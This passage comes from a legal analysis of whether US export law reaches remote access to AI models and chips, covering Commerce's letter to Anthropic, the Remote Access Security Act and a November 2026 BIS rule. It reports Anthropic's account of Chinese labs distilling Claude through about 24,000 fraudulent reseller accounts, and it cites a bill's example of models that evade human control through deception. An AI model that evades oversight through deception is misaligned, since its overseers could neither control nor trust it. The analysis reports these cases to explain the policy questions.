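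To use the rule on keys, the government would also have to treat the model as software. That would weaken its case against foreign users in the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not other software. The argument fits business customers with API keys better than people who sign in to a chatbot with a password they chose.

The separate rule on "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, does not help the government either. BIS defines the term as information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in an unencrypted form. This covers a password that opens a folder of weights, but not one that opens a chat window, because the chat user never gets the weights in any form.

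### The evidence on distillation

The government's best argument that access can amount to a transfer is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. If a user can reproduce what a model does by collecting enough of its replies, Commerce can argue that supplying them transfers the technology piece by piece.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

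| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

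None of this gave the laboratories Claude's weights. A model trained on Claude's replies has its own weights, which may differ in number and arrangement from Claude's. It is unknown how much of Claude's ability the laboratories obtained. Anthropic wrote that distillation can give a competitor powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It also wrote that these laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it published no comparison of their models before and after training on Claude's replies.

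A rough calculation shows what 16 million exchanges could and could not do. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens:

(16 × 10^6) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly 490 times as many, so the exchanges could not have replaced pre-training. They would have been more useful for improving a model the laboratory had already trained, especially at narrow skills such as coding. The copying may still have been important, because a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal at that stage.

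The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged only about 670, as many as a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. Anthropic says that a single prompt may look harmless, and that it recognises distillation by the large volume of similar prompts from coordinated accounts.

### Does distillation turn access into a release?

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to object code. An American company can give a foreign engineer in Boston the complete object code of a controlled program without making a deemed export, even though the engineer might be able to reconstruct the source code from it. If giving someone the entire program is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why sending them its output should be.

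This argument is persuasive about the student in Boston, but it does not help with a user in Paris, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For that user, the company has to rely on the simpler argument that it has not sent the model anywhere. Commerce could also object that BIS expressly excluded object code but has never excluded a model's replies. However, the company needs an exclusion only if the replies meet the definition of a release.

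A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a person can imitate what a machine does without learning how it works. Commerce might say that distillation is more dangerous than reverse engineering because it recovers a model's abilities rather than a program's text. That describes the risk fairly, but it relies again on the government's argument from capability.

Even if distillation were a release, the company might not be responsible for it. Section 734.15(b) requires authorisation from anyone whose act *causes* a release, to himself or to another person. When the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted that provision, it gave the example of a database break-in, where the intruder, not the "unwitting victim", causes the release. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names looks more like the intruder than an ordinary customer. The company could still be liable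 if it cooperated with the laboratory, or if it knew about the scheme and kept serving the laboratory.

Commerce could have used the distillation evidence for a narrower order requiring a licence to serve DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the resellers that supplied them. That would have matched the evidence much better than a letter covering every Canadian and every French student. It would still have faced the objection that access is not an export, but a judge might have been more willing to accept that millions of coordinated queries transferred something. Anthropic itself described distillation as a way for foreign laboratories to undermine export controls. The government could quote this in support of a new rule, but it does not show that existing controls cover distillation, because a practice can undermine a control by falling outside it.

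The January 2025 control on model weights is also a problem for the government, because BIS considered distillation there only in deciding whether the new model's weights needed a licence. It did not treat the queries as exports of the model that answered them.

### Did the letter cover API use at all?

After Bloomberg published the letter, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2026) objected in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that there was no export for Commerce to restrict. Lutnick had required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the models. If answering a prompt does none of these, Anthropic never needed a licence to answer one, and a court might not need to strike the letter down to protect ordinary users.

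On this reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for everyone without checking any customer's nationality, though it would have had to stop sending copies of the model abroad and keep its foreign engineers away from the weights. Schneider's guest McGuire, who had not seen the letter, found it unclear how the rules fitted together to regulate API access, but thought there were "probably ways you could do it".

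Other lawyers assumed that the letter did cover access. Mayer Brown read it as treating API access as a release, and called that position novel. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had expanded laws on technology transfers to target "the mere usage" of AI models. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to prevent "export of the service via API calls", including calls made by automated systems on behalf of foreign employees. The phrase does not fit the EAR well, since BIS does not control services as such, but the advice was sensible for clients who wanted to avoid a test case.

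Mayer Brown also suggested that BIS might have been trying to control the models' offensive outputs without claiming power over AI models in general. That reading would make the order easier to defend, but the letter did not mention outputs, and most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with hacking.

Lutnick's second letter suggests that Commerce believed it had already restricted access to the model. Axios quotes the letter's exemption for chosen partners as covering "deemed exports and reexports". If hosted access had never needed a licence, the exemption would have changed little for organisations that only used the model on Anthropic's servers. But Commerce cannot extend its regulation to hosted access just by believing that the regulation already covers it.

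Anthropic's decision to switch off both models is weak evidence of what the first letter meant. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. A company in that position might well obey an order that its lawyers think a court would reject.

### Sanctions on cloud services

Sanctions law can restrict a service even when no item crosses a border. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's Russia sanctions cover some "cloud-based services". IEEPA covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, so selling a Russian company access to software can be a prohibited transaction wherever the software is.

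Commerce might argue, by analogy with Treasury's approach, that supplying a cloud service is an export. According to the essay, this reasoning probably does not transfer, because the two departments apply different terms from different statutes. Treasury has to find a *transaction*, and selling access is one, whereas Commerce has to find an *export*, which for a deemed export means a release of technology or source code. If anything, the comparison helps Anthropic, because it shows that the government can restrict cloud services expressly when it wants to.

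The President could have tried to base the June order on sanctions law instead. The Harvard essay considers Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. But Executive Order 13873 was meant for imports, and it requires agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries, a category that would be hard to extend to Canada. The Berman Amendment might also be an obstacle. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which allowed Commerce to act in a single evening.

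Sanctions are much better suited to a smaller group of users. If the Treasury wanted to stop American companies from answering prompts from a named Russian intelligence agency, it would not need to prove that the agency had received any part of the model, though it would still have to deal with the Berman Amendment.

### How a court might decide

No court has ruled on whether someone who only queries a hosted model receives an export. Legion LegalTech argued in its complaint that the June order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser), but Commerce withdrew the order before the court ruled.

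On the present text, a company that serves ordinary users from American servers should win, because nothing that counts as the model leaves the country and the users do not learn its technology. The object-code analogy also supports the company when foreign users are inside the United States. Commerce has stronger arguments when a foreign engineer opens the weights file, when the company puts a new copy on a server in Ireland, or when a reply contains controlled technology. Rozenshtein found the legal framework for the order plausible on its face but thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export.

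The hardest questions for a judge would be whether "export" has a wider meaning in section 4817 of ECRA than in the EAR, and whether Commerce may rely on that meaning in a private letter without first changing its regulations. If the answer to both is yes, most of the arguments about the release definition would be much weaker. A judge could also avoid both questions by finding that neither provision Commerce cited supports a worldwide licence requirement, which would leave unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export.

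## The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this dispute by giving BIS express power over remote use. The House of Representatives voted to do so on January 12, 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has a narrower bill with the same name, S. 3519. Sponsors of both bills want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot legally buy. The sponsors say little about AI models, but the House text covers far more than chips.

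Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up the case for the bill in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Chinese company Tencent, for example, is not allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it secured the use of 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). This broke no American rule, because Tencent does not own the chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, estimates that remote use could increase China's access to advanced computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026.

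### What the House passed

The House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, leaves ECRA's definition of "export" alone and adds a separate category, "remote access", which has five elements:

- A foreign person gains access to an item subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is physically located.
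- The access is "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis".
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The foreign person can be in the United States. This definition could cover a French student in Boston who queries a model in Virginia, although the deemed export rule probably doesn't. A Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Texas is probably not a foreign person under ECRA, but Chinese engineers on its staff may be.

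Because the definition of remote access includes the Secretary's finding, BIS could not regulate remote access until the Secretary made one. Baker McKenzie infers that the bill might not affect every hosted service. But the word "could" in the definition makes the standard easy to meet, and the definition does not require published evidence. The finding also concerns the item, not the user, so a single finding about a powerful model would cover a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian spy.

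The list of mental states is oddly placed because it describes access by the foreign person, who is very unlikely to query a model by accident. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), reads it as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is accessing the item remotely. Agencies generally enforce civil export rules regardless of fault, but on that reading a provider that made reasonable checks and was still deceived by a false identity could argue that no "remote access" had occurred. The bill also states that it does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case, which under ECRA is wilfulness.

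The bill would add a power to "regulate the remote access of items" by foreign persons. Existing licence requirements for chips would not automatically extend to remote users. BIS would first have to specify which items need a licence and how it would review applications, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill also extends to remote access the ECRA provision that lets BIS inform individual companies that they need a licence. Commerce could then send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but under a statute that mentions remote access.

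The bill does not amend section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies that the June letter cited first. Section 4817 incorporates the Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials, but the bill's new power to control remote access would not. A company that objected to such a control would have to rely on the First Amendment rather than the exemption.

Violations would carry ECRA's ordinary penalties. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction. BIS could also bar a violator from remotely accessing items or providing access to them. These penalties would apply to users as well as providers, so a foreign laboratory that opened accounts under false names to distil a model could be breaking the law. BIS might struggle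 to collect a fine from a laboratory in China, however.

Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of any planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy, but it would not need the committees' approval. The duty covers "regulations", so Commerce might argue that it could send an is-informed letter without telling Congress beforehand.

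### The narrower Senate bill

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on December 17, 2025. This version covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents basic computing resources and runs its own software on them.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Items on the Commerce Control List |
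| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Secretary's finding | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
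| Fault | At least negligence | Not mentioned |
| End date | None | 10 years after enactment |

The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risks, including training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, attacks computers automatically, or evades human control through deception.

Some House members may have confused the two texts. According to the Congressional Record, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from four countries, and went through the same examples. That is the Senate's definition, while the text the House passed lists no countries or examples. A court would follow the text rather than his description.

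Neither bill had become law by December 4, 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In July 2026 the Senate bill was still waiting for a vote, and Freshfields thought that Congress might add the measure to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The others are probably the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which Chow (2026) mentioned in July when covering the plan in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to be among the three. If Congress does not pass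 it before the term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would a prompt count as remote access?

The purpose of the House bill suggests that customers can access a model's weights by sending text to a service that uses them, though a provider could argue otherwise. The sponsors wrote the bill to cover companies that rent chips in distant data centres. Those companies never receive the chips, so the bill would fail to cover them if "access" required receipt. The Secretary's finding also concerns "use of the item", and someone who has a model translate a contract is using its weights in the ordinary sense.

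The provider has a better argument about control, since a customer who rents a chip chooses the program and the data, while a chatbot user chooses only the prompt. The drafting history gives this some support. The 2024 bill covered access "to use the functions of the item", which closely describes the use of a hosted model, and the 2026 text omits that phrase. But the House may have thought it unnecessary. The better reading still seems to be that the bill covers access to hosted models. Baker McKenzie gives hosted software as an example of what the bill would cover, and IAPS concludes that the definition appears to include such software and therefore access to models.

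BIS might not need to show that weights are an item, because the program that runs them is clearly software. A prompt to a frontier model also normally runs on advanced chips, which are listed commodities, so a foreign chatbot user is arguably using a controlled chip remotely. Few supporters have discussed this, although FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bills, lists artificial intelligence alongside semiconductors among the technologies that adversaries access through the cloud.

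The House bill could therefore have given Commerce most of the legal power it lacked in June. The Secretary could have found that use of Fable 5 posed a serious risk and required a licence for every foreign user, even if the weights were only EAR99. The bill would not cover published weights, because they are not subject to the EAR and BIS generally treats its ECRA jurisdiction as covering the same items as the EAR. It could still cover a foreign company that ran a published model on rented American chips, because the company would be accessing the chips.

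The Senate bill would not cover ordinary hosted access, for two reasons. First, closed weights are no longer on the control list. The most computation-heavy closed models were listed under 4E091 when the senators introduced the bill, but BIS repealed that entry in November 2026. Second, the bill covers only rented infrastructure, and a chatbot is a software service. This second limit also defeats the argument based on chips. BIS could write a new entry for closed weights, but it would matter only in unusual cases, such as a Chinese company renting a server on which a developer had already installed its closed weights.

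IAPS wants the Senate to add "platform" services, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. It aims to cover companies that train models without renting bare machines. But this wording would probably also cover a Chinese firm that fine-tunes a closed American model through an API, since the work runs on listed chips. The word "operate" might also cover some ordinary API use. IAPS accepts that Congress could deliberately give BIS power over model access, but says Congress should set clear limits if it does.

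### Objections from cloud providers and others

Cloud companies have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. The bill could significantly disrupt these companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). In October 2025, AP's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* reported that four attempts in Congress to close the cloud gap had failed since September 2024, and that more than 100 technology industry lobbyists had tried to weigh in.

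NetChoice, a trade association that represents Amazon and Google, objected to a 2024 proposal that would have made cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It called the proposal burdensome, poorly targeted and likely to help foreign competitors, according to The Record. The same objections apply to this bill, because a provider cannot enforce a licence requirement for foreign users without identifying them.

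Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds strategic objections. China might retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. Data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. American intelligence agencies would also lose a possible source of information, since they can legally collect data on foreigners from American cloud providers.

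Tan also questions how much individual renters gain. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. A rough calculation suggests that this is too dismissive. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a year's work comes to:

2,300 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 7.2 × 10^25

That is nearly twice what Meta needed for Llama 3.1. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year. A leading lab also needs many chips for experiments and would not want to wait a year, but 2,300 chips are enough for serious work.

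The danger of pushing customers towards Chinese products is greater for models than for chips. Chinese chips are in short supply, so a company that loses access to rented Blackwells has few good substitutes, but one that loses access to an American chatbot can download a Chinese open-weight model.

### Does the bill show that BIS lacks the power now?

Critics of the June order can argue that Congress would not be considering a new power over remote access if BIS already had one. They can quote the sponsors in support. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on chips they access remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote the House bill, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of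 items".

Other statements are more cautious. McCormick's press release also says ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said current laws "do not explicitly cover" it, and IAPS says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. Congress often legislates to remove doubt, and a member who thought BIS probably already had the power would still have good reason to vote for the bill.

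An unenacted bill is also weak evidence of what an older statute means. The Supreme Court has called the views of a later Congress a "hazardous basis" for inferring the intent of an earlier one. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), it gave little weight to a failed proposal, partly because Congress may reject a change because it thinks existing law already includes it. Companies could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a major questions case in which the Court counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar schemes against the agency. But the House passed this bill by a wide margin, and the Senate has not voted it down.

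A law would be much stronger evidence than a bill. If Congress enacted the Senate text, a company could argue that Congress had considered remote access and chosen to control it only for four countries and for rented infrastructure, so BIS has no power over a Canadian's prompts. The House text would also imply that remote access is not an export, but it would give BIS express power over remote access, so BIS would not need to call it an export.

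McCormick's claim goes too far for some chips, even now. Tan points out that BIS can attach conditions to licences for chips going to foreign data centres, including conditions on who may use them remotely. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips without waiting for the bill. BIS has far fewer tools for chips that never leave the United States. The same is true for a model on a server in Virginia, because BIS has no export of hardware or weights to attach a condition to.

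## The November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced chips

On November 16, 2026, without waiting for Congress to act on remote access, BIS filed a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule controls the export of the chip itself, but the licence requirement depends on who will later use the chip over the internet. BIS did not claim that renting out a chip is an export. The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights.

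### Earlier ways of reaching cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have told Commerce when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce based the proposal on IEEPA, the sanctions statute, so it did not have to show that anyone had exported anything. The government would have learned who was renting chips and could have restricted accounts linked to cyberattacks, but most rentals would still not have needed a licence.

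Export controls on chips already depended partly on the nationality of the company acquiring them. Since November 17, 2023, advanced chips have required a licence if they are going to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including those companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence for the chips. On the usual reading, a Singaporean cloud company did not, even if it planned to rent every chip to a customer in Shanghai.

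BIS addressed part of this gap in May 2025 with guidance it issued when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Under the guidance, a licence might be required if a seller knew that a foreign cloud provider would use advanced chips to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model was for a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence purpose. The guidance also applied to a provider that already owned chips and later began such work. But a seller rarely knows what a model is for before it is trained, and an army may later use a model that was trained to write ordinary software.

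The guidance also warned Americans who assist with such training. Section 744.6 restricts Americans from supporting weapons projects or providing services to military-intelligence users. An American cloud company that knowingly rents chips in Virginia to a Chinese military-intelligence body could therefore need a licence, even though it exports nothing. BIS can also inform Americans that a particular activity needs a licence under the section. But the section does not cover most work for a commercial laboratory in China, and it does not bind a Malaysian cloud company that employs no Americans.

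In January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, it attached conditions on remote use. According to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the exporter must confirm that no banned party will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, because it may be a cloud company that rents the chips out. These conditions controlled remote use directly, but only for chips sold under those licences, and so did not cover chips in Malaysia or Japan that their owners had bought without needing a licence.

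### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 combines the 2023 test of a company's headquarters with the idea of controlling what happens in the data centre. A supplier needs a licence when these conditions are met:

- It exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology that the section covers.
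- It knows that someone will use the item in a data centre that gives "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for another company.
- That company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

Whether the rule covers a chip rental depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and it applies to data centres "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the affected data centres as being in embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

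A Japanese cloud company might order servers with 5,000 Nvidia chips, made in Taiwan, to rent to a laboratory in Beijing. The chips are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. Shipping them from Taiwan to Japan is a reexport, and a supplier that knows about the laboratory needs a licence. Building US-origin chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement because, as Morrison Foerster points out, suppliers cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American content.

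If the Japanese company bought the chips for Japanese customers and took on the laboratory a year later, no chip would move, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The owner or operator of the data centre would need the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. This requirement comes closest to licensing remote access itself. A Japanese company may need US permission before renting chips in Japan to a Chinese customer, because the United States still claims jurisdiction over the chips.

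The rule was harder to apply to data centres that already served such customers before it took effect on November 19. Their chips had arrived and their use had not changed, so there was no new export or transfer to license. BIS gave these data centres 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue "or face future export restrictions". The threat applies to future chip purchases, which suggests that BIS doubted it could treat continued use of existing chips as a violation. It should still influence providers that plan to keep growing, but it will have less effect on those that already have all the chips they need.

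Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users, need no licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception helps Chinese shopping and video companies with many foreign customers, but the chips that run a recommender can usually also train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exception therefore has to know what its customer is running, which the cloud provider that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not tell.

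A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The government considers chips sent to these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it will rent enough of the chips to a Chinese customer.

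### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS has used for chips since 2023. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can theoretically perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from changing the score simply by quoting a different format. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

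989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 TPP, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 333 of them. The two best-known rentals were far larger. Tencent secured 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider, and INF Tech rented 2,300 in Indonesia. If those chips performed like the B200, Tencent's would total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's would total about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

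A laboratory that stayed just under the threshold could not train a frontier model quickly. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them running for a year perform:

760 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24

Meta needed about four times as much for Llama 3.1. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop rentals for large-scale training, but it leaves plenty of room for improving an existing model. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude may have collected about 32 billion tokens of text. Using the formula from the Diffusion Rule, training a model that uses 50 billion weights per token on all of that text takes:

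6 × (50 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 9.6 × 10^21

The 760 chips would finish in about nine hours. So the rule does little to stop a laboratory from distilling an American model, even if it makes the laboratory's original model harder to train.

Customers might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their work. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with 500 H100s in each of three connected buildings therefore cannot count them separately. A customer might still avoid the threshold by renting 500 chips from each of three unrelated providers. However, training one model across all three would be slow and awkward, and connecting them closely enough to do it well might make them linked. A laboratory could more easily run a different experiment at each site.

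Providers also need to know whether to combine the computing power they rent to different Chinese customers. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, while Morrison Foerster refers to customers in the plural. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese firms, it is under the threshold on the first reading and over it on the second. A cautious provider would use the combined total. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and regards the threshold and the counting method as important subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

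### Prompts, and data centres in the United States

A Chinese company that sends prompts to a model in Ireland uses advanced chips too, though it never chooses them or runs its own programs on them. The words "direct or indirect access" and "to or for" are broad enough to include a provider that runs a model on its customer's behalf. BIS also says it wants to limit computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. The recommender exception also suggests that running a model counts, because a shop's recommender mostly runs a finished model, and the exception would have little purpose if only training counted.

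The provider's answer is that an API customer buys replies rather than computing power. The customer's prompts share chips with those of thousands of other people, and nobody assigns the customer a specific amount of TPP. This seems the better view for a customer who pays by the token. It is weaker for a customer who reserves a block of chips to run a model for its exclusive use, because that contract resembles an ordinary rental and the provider can count the chips.

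Few API customers would reach the threshold of 760 H100s anyway. MiniMax's use of Claude, the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported, came to about 26 billion tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange. If the campaign lasted a month and each chip processed 1,000 tokens a second, about ten chips could have handled all of it, so the control would not have stopped it.

Section 744.24 mostly does not apply to data centres in the United States, despite the words "wherever located". A supplier needs a licence only when it exports, reexports or transfers a chip in-country. Sending a chip from an American factory to Virginia is not an export, because the chip never leaves the country. A chip that arrives in Virginia from Taiwan is an import, not a reexport, because a reexport has to end in a foreign country. Changing the chip's use later is not an in-country transfer, because BIS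 defines that as a change within a *foreign* country. BIS's summary of the rule also refers to "overseas data centers".

A laboratory in Beijing that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent the same number in Virginia. The provider would still have to comply with sanctions and section 744.6, and might refuse for political reasons. The government can investigate an American provider more easily than a foreign one, so it may prefer that such customers rent from American providers. But if the rule's purpose is to deny Chinese companies computing power, leaving out chips in the United States is a large omission, which the Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to correct.

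The table shows how section 744.24 probably applies to several arrangements, leaving aside other controls such as the licence for chips going to Malaysia.

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese provider buys 5,000 H100s to rent to a laboratory in Beijing | Yes |
| The provider bought them for Japanese customers and later rents them to the laboratory | Yes, for the change of use |
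| A French provider with one data centre rents 500 H100s to the laboratory | No, below the threshold |
| A Chinese shop uses 2,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend products | No, because of the exception |
| The laboratory rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because no chip is exported or transferred abroad |
| The laboratory pays by the token for a model hosted in Ireland | Probably not |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its cloud-computing opinions without entirely overturning it. That is right, and it limits how much the rule helps the government with AI models. BIS relied on a physical product that it had already listed and that a customer in another country cannot use until someone ships it there. An American developer, by contrast, can give customers worldwide access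 to a model from servers in the United States without shipping anything.

BIS could use the same method for weights copied to a foreign data centre. It could require a licence to send a closed model to Ireland if the developer knew the model would serve named Chinese laboratories from there, and treat later service to them as a change of use. BIS would first have to establish that weights are an item. Even then, developers could avoid the rule by keeping the weights in Virginia and accepting slower replies. Someone who wants to run a data centre in Japan does not have that option.

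### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Providers and their suppliers have much at stake, because BIS can punish a company for a past violation even if it has since stopped.

The word "for" in the existing text leaves room for such a dispute. Since 2023, chips "for" a company headquartered in China have needed a licence. If a Malaysian provider bought chips solely to rent to one Chinese company, BIS could say the chips were for that company from the beginning. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated that suppliers should continue to seek licences for chips for companies headquartered in China, and that this requirement still applied despite its decision not to enforce the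 Diffusion Rule.

Providers can cite the advisory opinions in reply. Wiley states that before November 2026 American export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. Under the May 2026 guidance, bona fide data-centre operators also did not have to stop ongoing use if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that the old controls did not already cover these rentals.

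The providers have the better argument for ordinary rentals, in which a cloud company buys chips for its business and a Chinese firm becomes one of several customers. BIS would have a stronger case if the Chinese firm chose the chips, paid for them in advance and took over the whole data centre, because the provider's ownership might then be little more than a formality.

### Who will enforce it?

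John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it sent a message that America was serious about closing loopholes China had been "exploiting for years".

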